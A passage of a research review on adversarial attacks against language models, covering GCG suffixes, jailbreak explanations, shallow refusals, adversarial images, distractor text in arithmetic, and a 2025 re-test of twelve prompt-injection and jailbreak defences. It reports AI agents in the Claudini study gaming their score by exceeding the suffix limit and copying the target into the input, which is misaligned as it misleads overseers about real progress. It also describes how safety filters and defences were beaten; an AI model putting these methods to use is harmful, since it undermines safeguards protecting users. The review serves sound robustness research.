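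The difference seemed to come from the type of training. The three resistant models had undergone preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people or other models rate as better, while the more vulnerable ones had mostly been trained to imitate examples of good answers. Imitation was enough to make a model refuse plain requests but did little against optimised strings. Preference-trained models were hard to break even with strings optimised directly on them. Such strings raised Llama 2-13B-Chat's share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4.

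This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues measured on the smaller Llama 2. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how each team chose requests and judged answers. Meade and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful, and a smaller set of requests with fewer near-duplicates (25 of the original AdvBench instructions mention bombs). Chance also matters. Two of the three strings they optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 at once produced no harmful answers, so a single reported success rate may reflect a lucky run.

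Experiments on newer models also find that these strings transfer poorly between models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used 22 requests to optimise one suffix on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The suffix worked on 31.8% of 22 new requests to the same model. On the training requests, it worked 9.1% of the time against a model of similar size from the previous generation and never against the larger Gemma-2-9B. Transfer may also depend on which model the string was optimised on. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings from Llama 3.2, which was better trained to refuse, worked on a Qwen model more often than Qwen's strings worked on Llama.

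*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) is the most direct test on a recent commercial model. It adapted GCG to prompt injection by hiding the optimised string in an email or file that an agent reads during a task. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's order, such as sending a particular email. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, which was much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

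In the same study, a black-box attack called TAP did better than GCG. It uses a language model to write an injection in ordinary English and revise it based on the target's response. TAP reached 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poorer results to an unstable search, which often fails to lower L within a reasonable amount of computation.

By 2026, the 2023 shortcut of breaking a leading commercial model with strings from a small open one had largely stopped working. The leading models may still be vulnerable to strings of this kind. The failed transfer shows only that strings made for small open models work poorly on GPT-5, and outsiders can't run a gradient search on GPT-5 itself because OpenAI keeps its weights secret. A weak search can also miss attacks that exist, as Carlini and colleagues' puzzles showed.

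### Competing aims and gaps in safety training

In the same month as the GCG paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails in *Jailbroken*. The first is what they call "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. Following that instruction seems harmless, but a refusal after such an opening would be very unlike the text the model learned from.

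They tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Asking for an enthusiastic opening produced harmful answers to 22% of the requests, while asking for a plain greeting produced them for 6%. Forbidding the usual phrases of refusal produced harmful answers to 25%, and reversing those rules produced none. These controls show that the effect depends on the content of the instruction. The samples are small, however, so 22% is seven requests and 6% is two.

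The other reason, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training is much narrower than the pretraining that gives a model its abilities. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 from internet text, but presumably nobody had trained it to refuse requests written that way. In an attack that used the encoding, it gave harmful answers to 34% of requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 3%, and most of its replies were unusable because it couldn't decode the requests.

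This is one of the clearest cases of greater ability making a model easier to exploit. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix refusals, since safety training has to cover every new skill. However, they also found that some attacks worked less often on the more capable model. The best-known role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of requests to GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. But that training was narrow, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got a harmful answer from Claude v1.3.

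Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it lacked Base64, or change the training and see what happens. Correctly predicting which attacks would work supports the explanations, but other explanations might make the same predictions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the test by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually, to produce prompts further from anything in its safety training. It reports that the results support mismatched generalisation.

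### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A third explanation has stronger experimental support because researchers could test it on open models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer, with first token h₁ and remainder h₂₊. Then

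p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂₊ | x, h₁)

Training can bring the left side close to zero by reducing only the first factor, making the model almost certain to start with a refusal. The second factor may stay close to one. If it does, a model that gets past the first token will very likely give the rest of the answer. GCG searches for text that gets the model past that token.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they made it start with a phrase of apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. A few words at the start were enough to make the base model look almost as safe as the chat model. The two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer also differed greatly over the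 first few tokens and much less after that.

The reverse experiment gave a matching result. When the researchers started the trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%.

They then trained Llama 2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful. No human would naturally write such examples, which may be why normal training lacks them. After this training, a 40-token harmful start led to harmful content only 4.5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on a different set of harmful requests. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

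Making refusals deeper removed about half to two thirds of GCG's successes on this model, which is good evidence that shallow refusals cause much of the weakness. Almost a fifth of requests were still unprotected, and the attack still aimed only for an agreeing opening. An attacker who knew about the new training could aim for a longer stretch of harmful text. Attacks redesigned to beat a particular defence have undone many other defences.

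Later work on small open models supports the same account. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, in models attacked with GCG strings. The strings dominated attention at the few positions just before the reply begins and crowded out the harmful request. More universal strings did this more strongly, and damping the effect made the attacks less successful with little loss of usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged training lowered the probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Models trained this way also resisted harmful openings better.

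An instruction to open with agreement and a GCG string both get the model past its refusal, and it then continues the answer by ordinary text prediction. Base64 requests seem instead to prevent the refusal from starting. None of these attacks depends on the model being stupid, since GPT-4 understood the requests in Wei and colleagues' tests well enough to answer them, and the Base64 attack works only on a model that can read Base64.

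### Adversarial images

Many chat models also accept pictures. In open models that do, a vision network turns the picture into a set of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. An attacker with the weights can trace how every pixel affects the reply. Because pixels can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing the effect of replacing one token with another.

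This makes images far easier to attack than text. In the study that found text searches weak, Carlini and colleagues also attacked three open vision-language systems from 2023, including LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, all well below human level. They adjusted an image to make a chosen toxic opening more likely, and succeeded every time on all three. LLaVA needed changes only about a third as large as Mini GPT-4 did, although the two have similar designs. Since the picture reaches the language model as vectors, the attacks proved that some inputs could switch off the model's good behaviour. This result partly motivated the conjecture about text that GCG soon confirmed.

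Adversarial images transferred between models far less well than text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open systems. An optimised image always broke the system it was made for within 500 steps, usually for many different requests. It had almost no effect on any other system, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. Optimising a single image against eight systems at once was no harder than against one, but that image also failed on every system outside the eight.

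Schaeffer and colleagues found that only near-identical models shared a weakness. They tested several models that had started from the same weights and differed slightly in their training data. An image made for one of them raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for its original target. The effect gradually faded as a single model was trained further. An image optimised on eight models closely related to a target did transfer strongly, but an attacker would rarely have that many close relatives of a commercial model.

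*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) traces the difference to the projector. Language models represent text in fairly similar ways, but each projector turns images into vectors differently, so a pattern of pixels tuned to one projector has little effect with another. The attack did transfer when the researchers optimised the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels. This barrier may not be permanent. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) agrees that earlier image attacks often fail after small changes to the system, but presents an image designed to work across requests and models.

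Attackers can also use pictures that carry meaning, which they can make without gradients. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four such attacks on six leading models. One, which writes a harmful request in visual symbols and supplies a key to decode them, succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model far more capable than any in the 2023 studies. An equivalent text cipher succeeded 10.7% of the time. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to pictures. This is another example of mismatched generalisation, and like the Base64 attack, it requires a model capable enough to decode the request.

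### Claudini and the automation of attack research

GCG automated the search for strings, but people still designed the search. By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 successors, most of which adjusted the same scheme. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents took over the design work. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote search algorithms but never wrote attack strings itself. It had 33 earlier methods, their results and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each round it read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one.

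In the more telling of two experiments, the agent had to design an algorithm that finds a 15-token input which makes a model output ten random tokens, a task unrelated to safety. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can help. Over 100 trials on three small open models, the agent's best algorithm brought L to about a tenth of what the best of 25 earlier methods achieved, even after a standard program had spent 100 trials tuning each of them.

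The researchers then used the resulting algorithm, unchanged, on Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models that Meta built from its Llama 3 family. Meta had adversarially trained them to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted, and they had a reputation for resisting prompt injection. The attack aimed to make the model output the single word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The researchers tested it on 50 user instructions that the agents had never worked with.

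| Designer of the search | Success on the 70-billion-parameter model | Success on the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, tuned automatically | 82% | lower than both agents' |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model | 100% | 92% |

The attacks succeeded more often on the larger model, but the attackers also had ten times as much computing power for it. Each step on that model takes roughly nine times as much computation, so the two searches had about the same number of steps. The extra size gave no visible protection, at least on this test. The goal was also easier than what Hofer and colleagues required, because printing one word is harmless and doesn't take a sequence of correct actions.

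The 82% is as important as the 100%, because human-designed methods with tuned settings already beat the adversarial training most of the time.

In the other experiment, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 48% of the requests classified as safe. Two separate runs by Claude reached 75% and 80%, with quite different algorithms. The model behind such a filter may still refuse a request that gets past it.

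The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best L was about 18 times higher than with the full library. The agents also cheated at times. Late in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted limit and trying many random starting points, which improved its score in training but not on new targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target text into the input, and the researchers excluded that result.

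*Claudini* suggests that anyone proposing a defence should have to show that it survives this kind of automated research. It also suggests that some of GCG's earlier failures were probably due to a mediocre search. The FAR.AI essay of 2023 had warned that progress in machine learning would help attackers as well as defenders, and in *Claudini* an agent much more capable than its targets improved the attack without being told what it was for. The new algorithms still need the target's gradients, so anyone can run them on a model with published weights, but only the developer can run them on a closed model such as GPT-5.

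## Irrelevant text that makes models get sums wrong

Some attacks make a model give wrong answers on tasks that it is supposed to do and normally can. Unlike attacks on refusals, which get a model to use an ability that its developer wanted it to withhold, these attacks don't ask for anything forbidden. Much of the research uses arithmetic, where answers are easy to check.

### Arguing a model out of one-digit addition

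In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google DeepMind asked language models to add two numbers between 1 and 10, and put misleading text between the question and the place for the answer. They tested Google's PaLM 2 and versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. These models were sub-human overall, but small sums were well within their ability. The researchers easily found text that made every one of them answer wrongly.

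The text was grammatical English with bad logic. Some of it miscounted a bowl of fruit, and some appealed to an unusual number system. To find it, the researchers used a second language model as the attacker. Let x be the sum, w a wrong answer and a the inserted argument. The attacker wants an argument for which

p(w | x, a)

is high, meaning that the target probably gives the wrong answer after reading it. Nobody can solve for such an argument directly, so the method guesses and checks. The attacking model sees the sum and the wrong answer and writes an argument that might connect them. The researchers insert this argument into the question and keep it if the target then gives the wrong answer. If a share q of the arguments work, each success takes 1/q guesses on average. This is a black-box attack.

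The attacker could also choose which wrong answer the target gave. Steering a model to a particular number was almost as easy as causing any error, and for some types of argument every successful attack produced the chosen number. Large errors were usually easier to cause than small ones. Arguments written by GPT-4 worked best, and the Claude models were the most resistant. Freeman and colleagues found no clear trend between size and robustness within the PaLM 2 family.

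The task was harder than it sounds because the prompt broke off just before the answer. The model had to complete a passage that argued for the wrong number, without first working out the sum. In ordinary text, such a passage would probably end with the wrong number. This resembles the "competing objectives" that Wei and colleagues blamed for jailbreaks, except that here the tendency to produce plausible text conflicts with getting the sum right instead of with refusing a request.

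### What training and revision repaired

Freeman and colleagues then tried to repair a small version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward. The reward was 1 if the right answer appeared in the model's output and 0 otherwise. Some smaller models exploited this rule by printing lots of numbers among unintelligible text, but the version in the main experiments learned to give just the answer.

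The training helped against attacks that it hadn't included. The researchers wrote five attacks by hand, all of which nearly always worked on the untrained model. The training made four of them less effective. In one of these four, the prompt repeats a false statement about the sum. A single copy was enough to make the untrained model favour the wrong answer, but the trained model favoured it only when the prompt contained thousands of copies. The fifth attack, a long pseudo-philosophical argument about what numbers mean, remained effective.

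Small changes in wording could still undo the protection. When the researchers altered the few characters just before the answer, some attacks that had stopped working succeeded again, while others no longer worked. Training on 30,000 examples of the same kind gave about the same result on new attacks as training on 500. Too much training also damaged other abilities. After about 1,000 steps, the model became much worse at copying a short string from two examples, and its scores on two unrelated language tasks fell substantially.

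The other repair revised the model's answers instead of changing its weights. A larger version of PaLM 2 received the question, the first model's answer and a short list of rules for revising it, which included ignoring confusing details and trusting its own knowledge over the text. This brought the untrained model almost to the level of the trained one, but it required running a second model each time. Revision made the trained model worse, and Freeman and colleagues could not explain why. The reviser also reads the misleading text, so an attacker could target both models.

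### CatAttack

By 2025, companies were selling reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. One might expect such a model to notice that a sentence has nothing to do with the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested this with an attack they called CatAttack. The idea is easy to see in an invented problem:

*A baker makes 8 trays of 12 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? The baker's sister plays the violin.*

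The answer is 26 with or without the sentence about the violin. CatAttack looks for sentences like this one that make a wrong answer more likely when added to any problem.

Searching for text that misleads a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so the researchers searched against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning. They started with 2,000 mathematics problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the problem, received V3's answer and tried again, up to 20 times. V3 eventually answered 574 of them (35%) incorrectly.

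The researchers then gave these 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3. 114 of R1's answers were marked wrong, so about 20% of the attacks transferred. About half transferred to a smaller model trained on R1's answers. When people checked the successful attacks on R1, only 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.

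Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences from these that didn't depend on the problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a wrong answer. They added each to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times as often the models gave wrong answers with the added sentence as without it.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's answers |
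|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% and the smaller model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. This tripling is poor evidence that the added sentences had an effect, because the attacker had three chances in that row. If a model errs on 1.5% of single attempts and its errors are independent, it would make at least one error in three attempts 1 − 0.985^3 = 4.4% of the time, even if the sentences had no effect. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, which would lower these figures, so the sentences may well have had some effect.

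The rows for single sentences are a fairer test and show smaller effects. Doubling R1's error rate means an increase from about three problems in 225 to about seven. The sentence about cats, which gave the attack its name, had no effect on R1 and only slightly affected the smaller model, although the paper's abstract describes it as more than doubling the chance of an error. Chance may also have inflated the results of the first stage. If V3 gave a wrong answer 2% of the time to problems it had once solved, it would get a third of them wrong at least once in 20 tries.

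The added sentences also made answers longer, which costs more because providers charge by the token. Answers more than doubled in length in 32.5% of cases for the smaller model, 16.2% for R1, 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for its o3-mini. They more than quadrupled in 15.3% of cases for the smaller model and in under 5% for the others. Some of this growth is ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's answers to the same question differ in length.

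In one example, R1 solved a geometry problem correctly in 2,346 tokens. When a suggested answer of about 175 was added to the problem, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, made an early mistake, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem had mentioned it. This seems to be a different kind of failure from being distracted by a mention of a cat, because R1 treated the suggestion as evidence about the answer. A suggestion from an honest teacher would have been evidence.

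R1 and o1 were among the strongest models for mathematics in early 2025 but were still sub-human across the full range of intellectual work. Text without content has also misled models that grade other models' answers.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

Some of the evidence that irrelevant text harms models is weaker than it first looked. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on school-level word problems and reported large drops in accuracy after adding a clause that seemed relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

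*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so Claude wrote 945 new ones. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the added clauses could reasonably change the answer. One in a basketball problem, for example, said that a later review had counted three baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

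GPT-4o passed the cleaned-up test too, so better models can't explain the result. The original test probably measured how models treat ambiguous clauses, which some careful people would also use. The cleaned-up test has a weakness too, because a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were irrelevant. If the same clauses mislead GPT-5.5 and the other models, GPT-5.5 would tend to label them ambiguous and remove the cases the test is meant to find. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant and which were ambiguous, but the drop in accuracy disappeared with either selection.

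A larger experiment avoided ambiguity by using text with no meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of exam questions and compared the answers with those to the bare questions. For question i, let sᵢ be the model's chance of a right answer without the extra text, and tᵢ its average chance over ten different pieces of extra text. The change is Δᵢ = tᵢ − sᵢ, and over N questions

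average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 40 points. The researchers also measured the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Random variation alone makes both the instability and this drop positive, so they estimated its contribution and subtracted it. The results below, in percentage points, are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The models answered without a reasoning stage.

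| Model | Accuracy on bare questions | Average change | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy hardly changed for the OpenAI models, and GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning. But the meaningless text considerably changed the answers to a small share of questions, improving some and worsening others. Ten tokens produced part of this effect, and letting the models reason first reduced it but did not remove it. Different models failed on different questions, and the changes were uncorrelated between models. Meaningless text that makes one model get a question wrong is therefore unlikely to do the same to another model, unlike the strings that Zou and colleagues transferred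 from Vicuna to GPT-3.5.

Smaller open models still lose a lot of accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of Bengali word problems with added distractors, reports that a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models did much better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Distractors about people or things connected to the subject of the problem did the most damage. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that accuracy in mathematics held up fairly well as the number of distractors grew, but fell when the distractors resembled the information needed for the answer.

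*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between leading and open models. It scrambled competition problems by reversing words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled problems. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some kinds of scrambling.

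Irrelevant text has little effect on the average accuracy of the leading models of 2026. But Zhang and colleagues used random invented words, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used clauses from a model that was not searching for failures. These results therefore don't show how the same models would do against a search like CatAttack's.

### Whether people would be fooled

Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore the added sentences because they have nothing to do with the problem, but they didn't test this on anyone. Golikov and colleagues call their scrambled text trivial for a person to decode with pen, paper and the rules. Both claims are plausible. An adult probably wouldn't give up on 2 + 2 = 4 after reading a bad argument about fruit. But calling these failures adversarial depends largely on the comparison with people, and the evidence on how people handle misleading input is mixed.

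The closest human counterpart to a transferred attack comes from research on vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adapted many different vision models to imitate the early stages of human sight, then made small changes to images that misled those models. The changes also influenced how people classified the images when they had limited time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that such changes influenced people. An attacker can therefore shift some human judgements with changes developed on machines, but this is a much weaker effect than making people reliably mistake an elephant for a clock.

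Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the label a machine will give an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement between people and machines, which fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Much of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Guessing a machine's label is different from being fooled, so neither result contradicts Elsayed and colleagues.

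Studies of word problems are closer to CatAttack. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that a second calculation step made problems significantly harder for pupils in grades 3 to 6, but irrelevant numbers did not. The review *Word problems* says instead that irrelevant information lowers students' accuracy, because they believe they should use every number in the problem. The models did much the same with the basketball clause. Results for adults are also mixed. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* found that irrelevant numbers did no harm when a probability problem used clear frequencies, but needlessly descriptive text hurt people who were less confident with numbers.

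*Distraction during learning with hypermedia* reports an experiment in which interesting but irrelevant material, like the fact about cats, did little harm to students' scores. Students averaged 75.2% on easy problems without the material and 74.7% with it. On difficult problems, they averaged 60.7% without it and 62.1% with it. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, as Zhang and colleagues showed for models.

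So it is safe to assume that a person would not be fooled about one-digit addition. For CatAttack's sentences this is a reasonable guess, and for numbers that look as if they belong in the problem it is sometimes false. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because an attacker can test thousands of arguments on a copy of a model, which forgets each attempt, and keep the few that work. Nobody can do this to a person, and the distractors in the classroom studies were not selected for their power to mislead. The human results are therefore closer to a measure of average performance than of robustness.

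### Lack of skill and lack of robustness

Redwood's filter may have failed to infer that a falling crate had hit someone's legs because it had a limited understanding of stories. An attack on arithmetic can rule out a similar lack of skill, because researchers can also give the model the same problem without the irrelevant text. If the model reliably solves that version but fails when someone adds the irrelevant text, it has the skill but lacks robustness.

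GPT-4 was sub-human overall in 2023, but it could add two small numbers at least as well as people can, so its weaknesses elsewhere can't explain why it got such sums wrong under attack. R1 likewise answered 98.5% of the clean problems in CatAttack correctly, so further training in arithmetic could hardly have improved its results on them. A model could in principle match people on every clean task and still be misled by irrelevant text, a possibility the FAR.AI essay left open.

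In practice, it is hard to separate errors caused by irrelevant text from errors caused by weak arithmetic, because a model often solves a problem on some attempts and not on others. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text changed answers more on questions where the model was already unsure, though the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.21). Some of the changed answers therefore reflect unreliable arithmetic. Deciding what is relevant is also a skill, and a model that does every sum correctly may still be poor at it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and found that the model's attention to the added text was much higher when it answered wrongly.

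Training can make a model both more accurate and less stable, which suggests that unsure answers don't fully explain the instability. Zhang and colleagues tested Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Its accuracy and instability both grew during early training. Later, training on examples of good answers raised accuracy only slightly but made the model considerably less stable, and training on preferences increased both accuracy and instability. Two other small models were also less stable after this later training than before it. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 12B, rose from 58.5% to 78.5% on the bare questions, while the drop in its worst tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

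## Twelve published defences tested again by stronger attackers

Most of the models in the studies so far had no protection beyond their own training, but researchers and companies have published many defences that can be added. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) tested twelve of these defences again with stronger attacks. The team of 14 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

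### Fixed lists and weak searches

Nasr and colleagues found two faults in the earlier tests. Many developers tested their defence against a fixed list of attack prompts that other people had written to break older models. Others ran a general-purpose search such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. A defence can pass either test because the attack is weak, as Carlini and colleagues' puzzles had already shown for text searches. Some developers had also used known attacks to design their defence, so testing it on similar attacks made it look stronger than it was.

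An adaptive attack is redesigned to beat a particular defence. Cryptographers have long judged a system by whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Image-classifier researchers adopted the same standard after slight variations on known attacks repeatedly broke defences from leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well by this standard than image classifiers were a decade earlier.

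Their own attacks all follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working on the defended system, selects the most promising and revises them for the next round. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- A gradient search like GCG, which the team found unreliable and used against only one defence.
- A language model that reinforcement learning trained to write attacks, with 32 sessions of five tries for each target.
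- A search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising texts and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries.
- People, in a public contest.

The scoring step can give points to attacks that expose no weakness in the defence. In a test of one defence, the attacking model learned to raise its score this way by repeating a phrase many times. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

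### Four kinds of defence

The simplest defences change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on task. Successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching often presented the attacker's instruction as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the request did not help against them.

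A second group of defences trains the model on attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers applies the idea to jailbreaks. Most of the successful attacks on this group imitated messages from the system's developer. The agents in *Claudini* later broke Meta-SecAlign as well.

Filters use a separate classifier to check the model's input or output, without changing the model itself. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. Many of the attacks that got past them looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop these would also block many real office notes.

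The last group of defences relies on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has evidently taken control of it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the outside text. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only in the first run. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence, and 95% with the published description.

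### Success rates with fixed and adaptive attacks

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does office work, such as reading a calendar or sending messages, and the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The table gives results for two sub-human models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The fixed attack is a single standard text. The adaptive attack is the search, and its success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 tries worked. The median covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

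| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
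| with Model Armor (a Google filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, built from it | 5% (2% in its developers' test) | 96% | 37 | 73% |

PIGuard and MELON are the clearest examples of the problem, because the fixed attack never beat them on Gemini but the search usually did. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced even the fixed attack's success on Gemini.

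The team attacked the other four defences mainly with the trained attacker. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds a protective string to the prompt, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every test case against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model would.

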